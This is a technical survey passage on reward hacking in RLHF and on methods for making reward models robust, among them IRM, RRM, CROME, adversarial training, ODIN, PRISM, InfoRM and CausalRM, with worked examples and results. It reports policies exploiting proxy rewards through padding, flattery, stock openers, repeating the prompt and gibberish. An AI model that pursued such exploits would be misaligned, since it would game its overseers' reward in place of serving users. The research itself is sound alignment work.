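Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out when the IRM objective finds the right features. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while d_e "environmental" features have a relation to it that varies between environments. When the inputs are a linear mixture of all these features, the best solution to the IRM objective is the invariant predictor if and only if there are more than d_e training environments.

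With too few training environments, a combination of unstable features can look stable. Suppose that length and flattery are the only two environmental features, each with a variance of 1. In one environment, good answers are one unit longer than average, bad answers are one unit shorter, and flattery is unrelated to the label. In the other, the two features swap roles. The sum of length and flattery then has the same relation to the label in both environments, so it satisfies the IRM constraint, and it classifies 76% of answers correctly in each. In a new environment where the relation between length and the label is reversed and flattery is still irrelevant, the sum classifies only 24% correctly. A third training environment where neither feature was related to the label would have exposed the problem.

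Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with too few environments, a predictor can satisfy the constraint using only environmental features, and that it makes fewer errors than the invariant predictor wherever those features are predictive enough. Training may therefore select a predictor that ignores the invariant features. Reward models could face this problem because preference data typically come from a handful of sources, while text has many features that could be unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues called their theorem pessimistic because the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the model, although two were often enough in their experiments.

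IRMv1 also has a weakness that more environments can't fix. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while the colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The table gives the losses. "Relaxed IRM" is the version that only checks whether rescaling the prediction would lower the loss.

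| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Relaxed IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Relaxed IRM does worse than ordinary training on the kind of shift it was meant to handle. For any fixed predictor here, the gradient in the penalty is a linear function of how often the colour disagrees with the label. If the gradient is zero at disagreement rates of 20% and 25%, it is zero at every other rate. The predictor in the last row therefore has zero penalty even in the test environment, where it does badly.

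IRMv1 can also fail by learning nothing. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) tested it on three classification tasks, and with one optimiser its loss was 0.69 on all three, the same as always answering "50%". A different optimiser gave test losses of 0.47 to 0.69. With that optimiser, the paper's proposed replacement principle had losses of 0.29 to 0.64, compared with 0.24 to 0.58 for an oracle.

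### Far from the training data

All of this assumes that the inputs are linear mixtures of features, which describes text poorly. For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies the IRMv1 penalty and still fails under a large shift. They draw a ball around each training environment's average, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside these balls, but elsewhere it uses all the features, as a predictor trained in the ordinary way would.

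With 100 environmental features, for example, the balls can be large enough that at most about 4 in a million training examples fall outside them. Those few examples barely affect the penalty, and the predictor's loss on them is lower than the invariant predictor's. If the features have unit variance, examples typically lie about 10 units from their environment's average. Suppose there are five training environments and a new one whose average lies 45 units from each of theirs and from the mirror images of those averages. More than 99.9% of the new examples then fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like an ordinary one. If the relation between the environmental features and the label has also reversed strongly enough, the theorem implies that the predictor's error rate in the new environment is above 97%.

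The theorem shows that the objective does little to discourage this predictor, not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues reply that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so a model can memorise where each one lies. They cite Ahuja and colleagues, who argue that IRM has an advantage over ordinary training only when the environments overlap a good deal. This narrows the theorem's scope but doesn't help much with over-optimisation, because hard optimisation produces outputs that were very rare in the original data.

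### Recent uses with language models

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes DIAL, a method for achieving a different kind of invariance. DIAL trains a reward model on labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled text from another. A second network, the critic, estimates the distance between the reward model's internal representations of the two domains, and the reward model learns to reduce that distance.

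Arjovsky and colleagues objected to matching distributions in this way because the true cause may be distributed differently across environments. In the linear example, X₁ has a variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, so a method that requires identical distributions would have to discard or distort it. The objection would be especially serious if a developer tried to match the distributions of the reference policy's outputs and an optimised policy's outputs. Optimisation is supposed to make good answers more common, and a representation with the same distribution before and after optimisation couldn't reflect that improvement.

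In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply invariance to the policy instead of the reward model. Their environments are the different forms a request can take, such as a multiple-choice question, which a program can mark, or an open-ended prompt, which often needs a learned judge. A V-REx penalty can shrink the gap in scores between the two by making the model worse at the questions it answers well, so their method holds the multiple-choice result fixed as an "anchor" and adjusts only the open-ended answers. If those answers score below the anchor, training reinforces the better ones. If they score above it, the method treats the excess as a sign of reward hacking and lowers their probability.

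In tests on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, Wang and colleagues report gains of 12.71% in accuracy across different forms of the same task and 33.49% in consistency on unfamiliar ones. The method requires a checkable version of each task. It also compares average scores, so a judge that overrates some bad answers and underrates as many good ones could match the anchor perfectly.

### Shifts that an optimiser chooses

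Researchers who study changing environments often analyse the worst case, but Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that nobody expects an adversary to choose the test environment. That remark is less reassuring for a reward model, because training steers the policy towards outputs that the proxy overestimates. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that performing well under every extrapolation with negative weights is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

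The four-answer example shows how little a developer may learn from sampled environments. Suppose the developer collects comparisons from many countries, each with its own mix of answers A, B and C. Quality equals length plus one in every mix, so length exactly meets the definition of an invariant feature. Distributionally robust optimisation doesn't help either, because no mixture of these environments contains D.

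More environments also can't correct an error that all the labellers share. IRM selects features with a stable relation to the label. If labellers everywhere prefer longer answers, length is a stable cause of their choices, so IRM would keep length as a feature even if it contributes nothing to the true reward.

A developer could instead use several stages of training as the environments, by labelling outputs from each stage. In the linear example with v = 1, suppose the assistant starts to fake ratings for some customers, which raises the noise in X₂ from 1 to 10. The best weight on ratings falls from 0.5 to 0.09. Ordinary training on both stages together gives a weight of 0.15, so a fake increase of 10 points still raises the proxy by 1.5. Because the best weight differs between the stages, IRM with a strong enough penalty removes ratings from the reward.

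This works for an exploit that has already begun. But the policy can then start exploiting another feature whose relation to the label has been the same at every stage so far, and the developer can detect this only with labels from a later stage. Even the causal feature is safe to reward only while its relation to the true reward holds. For example, customers may be happier when an assistant deals with their problem more thoroughly, but perhaps not if each call lasts three hours.

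## Training pairs that teach a reward model what to ignore

A developer who collects data from several environments relies on the spurious features varying between them. The developer can instead create that variation by making pairs of answers that differ in length or format but not in quality, and training the reward model to score both answers in each pair the same.

### Counterfactual invariance

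Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this goal a formal definition. Let z be the value of a feature that shouldn't matter, and let y(z) be the answer as it would have been with that value and everything else held fixed. A reward is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

$$r(x,\,y(z)) = r(x,\,y(z'))\quad\text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'.$$

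A small causal graph shows how length can predict preference labels without improving an answer:

$$\text{length}\;\leftarrow\;\text{writer's skill}\;\rightarrow\;\text{correctness}\;\rightarrow\;\text{label}$$

Suppose half of all answers come from a strong writer, who is correct 90% of the time and gives a long answer 80% of the time. The rest come from a weak writer, who is correct 50% of the time and gives a long answer 20% of the time. Labellers care only about correctness. When they compare a correct answer with a wrong one of a different length, they pick the longer one 77% of the time. Length therefore predicts the label, although lengthening a wrong answer doesn't make it correct.

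Format can predict labels in the same way if skilled writers use more headings. Agreement with the user can too, because users who state an opinion are often right. Labellers may also like long or flattering answers, in which case length or flattery affects the label directly.

The definition requires naming the feature carefully. If longer answers contain more useful detail, a reward that is invariant to length must also ignore that detail, so a developer probably wants invariance to padding instead.

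Ordinary data can't show whether a reward is counterfactually invariant, because nobody sees the same answer both with and without padding. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariant predictors satisfy certain statistical conditions, such as equal average scores for long and short answers, but which condition applies depends on the causal graph. In the example above, 82% of long answers and 58% of short ones are correct, so a reward for correctness alone would give long answers a higher average score even though it is invariant to length. Forcing the averages to be equal would make the reward model undervalue correctness.

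*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) shows that passing a statistical test doesn't limit how badly a predictor can violate counterfactual invariance. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) shows that a feature can stop predicting the label in the data and still fail to be invariant. Training on pairs is a more direct approach, because the pairs can include both versions of an answer.

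Even exact invariance to one feature protects against only some shifts. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor that performs best on the training data remains the best invariant predictor after the link between the feature and the label changes. The proof assumes that the causal relations and the overall distribution of labels stay the same. Successful optimisation changes the distribution of labels, so the result doesn't cover it.

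### Pairing answers with other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides what determines a label into how well each answer serves the prompt and an "artifact", which depends on the answers alone. Artifacts include length, bold type and stock phrases. Liu and colleagues point out that if the two parts are perfectly correlated, ordinary comparisons can't show whether the artifact affects the label. Length and quality are correlated this way in answers A, B and C in the first section.

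Their method, robust reward model training (RRM), creates new comparisons by mixing up prompts and answers:

1. For each prompt, take its preferred and rejected answers, and add the preferred and rejected answers to two other random prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs, 14 of them new.
2. In the eight pairs with one answer to the right prompt, label that answer as the winner.
3. In the six pairs where both answers belong to other prompts, label the result a tie.
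4. Run an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its predicted probability is wrong by at least 0.2.
5. Train a new reward model on these pairs and the original ones.

In the new pairs, before filtering, a long answer is as likely to be the off-topic loser as the on-topic winner, so length doesn't predict the label, and nobody has to identify length as a problem for this to happen. The preferred answer was longer in about 60% of the 700,000 original comparisons. The final training set had 2.4 million examples, with lengths more evenly balanced.

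On RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for testing reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%. On reasoning, it fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and coding.

They also used the reward models to choose and train policies, and an automatic judge compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

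| Policy | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

RRM clearly reduced the reward for length. But the best-of-n tests didn't optimise hard enough for over-optimisation to appear, since even the ordinary reward model gave better results with 64 samples than with 8. Best-of-64 moves the policy only 3.2 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues tested up to about 10.

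Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the new pairs removes the arrow from artifact to label. The proof is about the labels, which a network can fit in more than one way. For example, a reward model could give every off-topic answer zero and every on-topic answer a positive score that rises with its length. It would get all the new pairs right but still reward length among on-topic answers, and a policy writes almost only on-topic answers. The shorter answers in the table suggest that training didn't fully produce this scoring rule, but the new pairs don't prevent it.

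The method also misses features that depend on the prompt. For example, whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said, so agreement isn't an artifact in this sense.

### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add pairs that show what the reward model should respond to. Their method, CROME, first asks a language model which attributes, such as accuracy or relevance, make an answer to a given question good. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version is labelled the winner.

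Such a rewrite can't isolate an attribute completely. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the pair could teach the reward model to value length. CROME therefore takes the same two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. It does this with the original pairs too. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, each tie adds

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

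to the loss. This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a gap of one point and 1.55 for a gap of three.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewriting answers so that the two in a pair would differ only in spurious features. In one version, the language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but kept the rejected answer's style. This gave the best results on reworded inputs, while using unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. The rewrites were imperfect because changing an answer's style can also change its content.

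A theorem supports the method in an idealised setting, where every attribute is either present or absent and each rewrite changes exactly one causal attribute. The number of training examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so going from a thousand features to a million would roughly double the examples needed. But the theorem assumes that causal attributes never affect spurious ones. That assumption fails when clarity affects length, which is one reason CROME needs ties.

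The table gives RewardBench accuracy for three reward models that compare answers in pairs, all built on the same 9-billion-parameter language model.

| Training method | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| CROME | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

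RRM lowered accuracy on safety here and raised it on reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the reverse with different training data, so RRM's effect on each category evidently depends on the data.

CROME's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6 when Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, produced the rewrites instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method matters more than the language model's knowledge. But the drop suggests that much of the gain came from Gemini's ability to identify what makes an answer good.

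For a test under optimisation, they used each reward model to pick the best of n answers and had GPT-4 compare the picks.

| n | CROME's pick wins | Ordinary model's pick wins | Tie | CROME's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Srivastava and colleagues argue that CROME's consistent gains at larger n show robustness to rare spurious features. But its win rate rose because ties became rarer, as expected when two reward models choose from more answers, and its share of the decided comparisons hardly changed. Best-of-32 also moves the policy only 2.5 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. An exploit that the policy produces once in 10,000 answers would appear in only 0.3% of batches of 32.

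### Tests with reworded inputs

A reward model can score well on a benchmark by using shortcuts in the benchmark. In RewardBench's maths questions, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, and the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%.

The swap is one of 28 changes in their benchmark that should leave the correct ranking the same. Others include paraphrasing, adding typos, putting quotation marks around the text and renaming the variables in a program. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, often falling below chance. The most accurate of seven models on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

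To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training answer y into ỹ and penalised differences between the two scores:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here s is the score from the training data, and α was usually 10. The table compares this reward model with an ordinary one.

| Category | Ordinary, original pairs | Ordinary, reworded pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, reworded pairs |
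|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helped with changes quite unlike paraphrasing. In the chat category, the average drop in accuracy from all the other changes shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3, which is good evidence that training on one kind of variation can protect against others. However, a smaller drop does not always mean a more accurate model. In the safety category, the drop shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8, but the new reward model was less accurate on both the original and the reworded pairs.

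CROME also improved accuracy on reworded pairs, although it was not trained on these rewordings, and it was more accurate than competing methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewording that Srivastava and colleagues reproduced. Its accuracy still dropped by 19.8% between RewardBench and the reworded version, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the brittleness remained.

Wu and colleagues tested the penalised reward model under optimisation using best-of-64 sampling. A language model judged the answers chosen with it to be better up to 59% of the time. The same language model had generated the paraphrases, which makes it a less independent judge.

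### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use optimisation itself to find the training pairs. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy to write answers that the target reward model r₁ scores highly and a second reward model r₂ scores poorly. As long as r₁ gives the answer more than the starting policy's average score for that prompt, the adversary's reward is

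$$r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y),$$

with λ usually above 1. Otherwise, the adversary gets a much lower reward. The researchers keep the answers on which the two models disagree by an unusually large amount. They pair each one, as the loser, with an above-average answer from the starting policy, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

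Disagreement was a useful warning only when it was large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 among the adversarial policy's answers, but almost zero (−0.05) among ordinary answers.

The attacks succeeded against three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. People judged the adversarial answer worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the tested pairs respectively, although the reward model had scored it higher. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

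Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies with reinforcement learning, which makes theirs the most demanding of these tests. In a gold-model experiment, the gold score peaked only slightly higher with Adv-RM than with ordinary training, but it fell much less afterwards. In a second experiment with human preference data, two large language models and a separate reward model judged the policies. Policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model. RRM was a strong competitor under the same conditions, but its policies were less stable.

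RewardBench would hardly have revealed the difference. Adv-RM scored 84.0% and the ordinary reward model 83.3%.

The method takes about three times the compute of ordinary training. It also can't find an answer that both reward models overrate, and adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect this is because the adversarial answers were too similar to one another. The attack's failure after two rounds therefore shows that this adversary could find no more exploits, but a different one might.

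### Features that nobody listed

The main objection to training pairs is that they protect only against features that a person or model varied when making them. A policy may exploit features that nobody would think to vary.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to write stories and another to reply to counselling patients, using reward models fitted to human preferences. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. About 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. In both tasks, scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

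Even well-known biases are hard to remove. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and the order of the answers.

One reply is that training pairs can cover features without naming them. RRM balances every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. To test this, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred training answers. They then added it to some of a policy's sampled answers and used each reward model to select the best of 8 or 64. RRM selected fewer answers with the added phrase than the ordinary reward model. Wu and colleagues' penalty on paraphrases also helped with other changes, which supports the reply.

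But RRM wouldn't teach the reward model to ignore the exploit of repeating the prompt, because only an on-topic answer repeats it. The new pairs might even strengthen that exploit, since they always favour the on-topic answer.

Another reply is that software can search for unlisted features. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search that found shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, without a list of features to look for. In the safety questions, certain apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly, and in the factual questions markdown headers largely predicted it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that examined 50 pairs of answers, identified six possible exploits and used them to create new training data. The retrained reward models did better on two bias benchmarks, but these measure accuracy, not what happens under optimisation.

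Baldo and colleagues tested whether a policy can still exploit a reward model after such repairs. They retrained a reward model on the exploits their search had found during training, and the policy still learned to exploit it. Their main method instead keeps adding penalties while the policy trains. This gave better results than using the reward model alone, even after they had retrained it.

Partial invariance may also be too weak, since even a small overrating can dominate when the KL penalty is light. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any answer that begins with "Okay", and these answers are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. If the reference policy begins 1% of its answers this way, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 does so 60% of the time. To keep the share below 2%, the bonus would have to be less than 0.07 points. With a bonus that small, the reward model would predict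 that an answer with "Okay" beats an otherwise equal one less than 52% of the time. A reward model could pass most tests with reworded inputs and still have many biases of that size.

The evidence supports using training pairs to delay over-optimisation. It is strongest for adversarial pairs, which Bukharin and colleagues tested with reinforcement learning and several judges. It is weaker for CROME and the paraphrase penalty, whose tests under optimisation stopped at 32 and 64 samples. None of these experiments shows that a reward model stays reliable however long the policy trains.

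## Removing unwanted features from a reward model's score and representation

A developer who can measure an unwanted feature, such as length, can change the loss instead of adding training pairs. Other methods compress or split the network's internal representation to try to remove features that nobody has measured.

### Length penalties and separate heads

The simplest fix subtracts α·L(y) from the score, where L(y) is the answer's length in tokens. It charges as much for useful detail as for padding, and no single α stays right, because the covariance between reward and length changes as the policy changes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, therefore build the correction into the reward model. Their network has two output layers, or heads, one producing a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The sum of the two has to explain the comparisons, while an extra term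 in the loss steers length into the second head:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q,L)\big|-\rho(r_L,L).$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when r_Q is uncorrelated with length and r_L is perfectly correlated with it. Another term penalises overlap between the two heads' weights. The developer discards the length head before training the policy.

On 22,065 comparisons of assistant answers, the two-head reward model cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues then trained many policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms and compared them at equal average lengths. At 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the best policies trained with the two-head model above the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model was combined with a length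 penalty and reward clipping. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the policies trained with the two-head model.

Despite the near-zero correlation, the two-head model still tended to score longer answers higher. Labellers had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model agreed with them on 86.8% of those pairs and 39.3% of the others, and the two-head model on 82.4% and 45.4%. These figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and the two-head model in about 73%. The correlation is probably near zero because it pools answers to different prompts, so a preference for longer answers to the same prompt can be cancelled out by a tendency to give lower scores on prompts that need long answers. A policy can still exploit the preference for longer answers, since it chooses its answers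 but not its prompts.

### Matching whole distributions of scores

A score can also depend on length without being correlated with it. Suppose short, medium and long answers are equally common, and a reward model gives short and long ones 1 point and medium ones 0. The correlation with length is zero, but medium answers get different scores from the rest.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalise any such difference. They sort answers into bins by length, or by another spurious feature, and add up the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between every two bins' scores. For score distributions P and Q, its square is

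$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]+\mathbb{E}[k(v,v')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)],$$

where u and u′ are scores drawn from P, v and v′ are scores drawn from Q, and k measures how similar two scores are. With k(u,v) = exp(−(u−v)²/2), the squared discrepancy between medium and long answers in the example is 0.79. It would be zero only if the two distributions were identical.

The unconditional version of the penalty compares all answers across bins, while the conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. The right version depends on why length predicts the label. In the previous section's example of skilled writers, when each pair has one correct answer, the unconditional version penalises a reward for correctness and the conditional version does not. If length is unrelated to quality but labellers like it anyway, some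 long answers win despite being worse, so the long winners have lower quality on average than the short ones. The conditional version then penalises a reward for quality alone, and the unconditional version is the right one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal distributions are only a necessary condition for counterfactual invariance.

To test the penalty, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of 1,727 examples, then trained policies with PPO. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 63% and the conditional one to 20%. In a test of discrimination between demographic groups, the unconditional penalty had the lowest average bias coefficient, at 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121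 for the ordinary reward model.

### PRISM and its group of edits

PRISM, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, handles several shortcuts at once. Its theory treats edits such as lengthening an answer or changing its tone as a group 𝒢. A group is a set of transformations in which any two combine into another member and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Given a kernel κ, which measures how similar two answers are, the invariant kernel averages it over all edited versions of both:

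$$K(y_w,y_l)=\int_{\mathcal{G}}\int_{\mathcal{G}}\kappa(g\,y_w,\;g'y_l)\,d\mu(g)\,d\mu(g').$$

The measure μ spreads weight evenly over the group. Editing either answer leaves K unchanged, since the average already covers every edited version.

Nobody can compute this integral for text, so the theory approximates it with random features:

1. Draw random directions, called templates, in the space where vectors represent answers.
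2. Apply a random sample of the group's transformations to each template.
3. For each template, record what share of the transformed copies has a dot product with the answer's vector below each of a series of thresholds.
4. Collect these shares into a vector Φ(y). The dot product of two answers' vectors then approximates K.

If someone edits an answer y with a transformation h, the dot product of hy with a transformed template gt equals the dot product of y with h⁻¹gt. Because h⁻¹g is also in the group, the edit only reshuffles the transformed templates, and Φ stays the same apart from sampling error.

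That step needs every edit to have an inverse and to preserve dot products. Some edits qualify, such as swapping a boxed answer for one under a heading and vice versa, which undoes itself when repeated. Shortening doesn't, because different answers can shrink to the same summary, and no single edit could turn that summary back into each of them. A change of tone can likewise give two different answers the same wording. The theory also assumes that the edits form a compact group, which ensures that they can be averaged with equal weight. But there is no limit to how many sentences can be added to an answer, and no probability distribution gives every number of added sentences the same weight. The theory therefore fits a few reversible changes of format, but not the edits it is mainly meant to cover.

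The practical version of PRISM is much simpler. It measures shortcut features Φ_j directly, including length, variety of vocabulary and GPT-4o's ratings of flattery, and uses

$$K_{\text{inv}}=\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\Big),$$

where the weights α_j add up to 1 and ω_j sets the scale for each feature. The loss is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\Delta_i-\lambda_1K_{\text{inv},i}\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\rho(r,\Phi_j)^2,$$

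where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. The last term, the decorrelation term, penalises any correlation between the score and a shortcut feature.

Despite its name, K_inv isn't invariant to these edits, because lengthening one answer changes the difference in length and therefore K_inv. When the two answers have similar shortcut features, K_inv is close to 1, which requires a slightly larger gap between their scores. This sensibly gives more weight to pairs that the shortcuts can't explain, but λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in the experiments, so the extra weight is at most 11%. Swapping the two answers doesn't change K_inv, so it can't favour the shorter or the longer one. Any correction in one direction has to come from the decorrelation term, which resembles the one in the two-head model.

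Ye and colleagues trained PRISM on about 796,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to style, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Its average accuracy was 71.0%, against 70.1% for the next best model, but on the hardest level it got 46.9% right, while one competitor got 53.0%. Their theorem bounds the loss on data drawn from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover a policy that has moved away from that distribution.

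### Compressing the representation

All the methods so far need someone to name the unwanted feature. *InfoRM*, which Miao and colleagues (2024) introduced, tries to avoid this by limiting how much information about an answer can reach the score. The network turns each answer y into a random vector s and computes the score from s. As *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) sets out, training maximises

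$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(s_w)-r(s_l)\big)-\lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}[p(s|y_w)\|\psi]+\mathrm{KL}[p(s|y_l)\|\psi]\big)\Big],$$

where ψ is a distribution that doesn't depend on the answer. If ψ is a standard normal distribution, a component of s that follows it for every answer costs nothing and carries no information. A component with mean 2 and variance 0.25 for a particular answer costs 2.3 nats, so training should keep it only if it helps to predict preferences.

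Compression removes features that don't help predict the labels. This can include some spurious features, but many spurious features do help. In the example of the skilled writers, length adds nothing once the network can identify the correct answer, so the network can discard length and still predict the labels equally well. But length still helps if the network can't identify correct answers reliably, or if labellers like long answers for their own sake.

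### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe, adds a second compartment. It encodes the language model's internal vector h as two random vectors, z^c for what should matter and z^n for the rest. Only z^c feeds the score. A decoder has to reconstruct h from both, so that training doesn't simply discard information. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to guess the preferred answer from z^n, and the encoder learns to defeat it. The encoder minimises

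$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(z^c)+\lambda_1\mathrm{KL}_c+\lambda_2\lVert h-\hat h(z^c,z^n)\rVert^2+\lambda_3\mathrm{KL}_n-\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(z^n),$$

where ℒ_pref is the usual preference loss, the KL terms compress the two vectors, ĥ is the decoder's reconstruction and ℒ_adv is the adversary's loss.

The adversary clears useful predictors out of z^n, whether they are causal or spurious. Suppose quality q and length ℓ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and labellers choose the answer with the larger q + ℓ. The intended split would put q in z^c and ℓ in z^n. But q alone predicts only 75% of the choices, and the adversary could predict 75% from ℓ. A different split does better on both counts:

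$$z^c=\frac{q+\ell}{\sqrt2},\qquad z^n=\frac{q-\ell}{\sqrt2}.$$

Now z^c predicts every choice, z^n is independent of the choices, and together they still reconstruct q and ℓ exactly. The two new variables are also independent and normal with variance 1, so the KL terms give the intended split no advantage either. The intended split therefore scores worse on the objective than one whose "causal" part rewards length as much as quality.

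In experiments, CausalRM did better than this example suggests. Yang and colleagues added a stock phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers, then tested reward models on data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, InfoRM lost 4.0 and CausalRM lost 1.7. InfoRM compresses its representation but doesn't split it, so compression may explain most of the improvement.

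The CausalRM maths experiment has a more reliable true reward than most, because a policy's final answer is either right or wrong. Policies trained against the ordinary reward model or InfoRM got worse during training while their proxy scores stayed high, whereas CausalRM's proxy and true scores moved together. The policy trained against InfoRM became far worse than the model it started from, even though InfoRM's accuracy on fixed pairs was close to the ordinary model's. However, this InfoRM result comes from a re-run by a competing method's developers, and a poor choice of settings could have contributed.

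### What would make a split identifiable

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Locatello and colleagues that separating a representation into its true factors without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) work out two sets of assumptions that are enough for reward models.

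In the first case, the developer can measure the spurious feature or a stand-in for it. If the text determines its hidden variables, and the variables that depend on the measured feature respond to it strongly enough, the developer can recover the variables independent of that feature, up to a relabelling that loses no information. In the example above, measuring length lets the developer distinguish q from (q + ℓ)/√2, because only q is independent of length.

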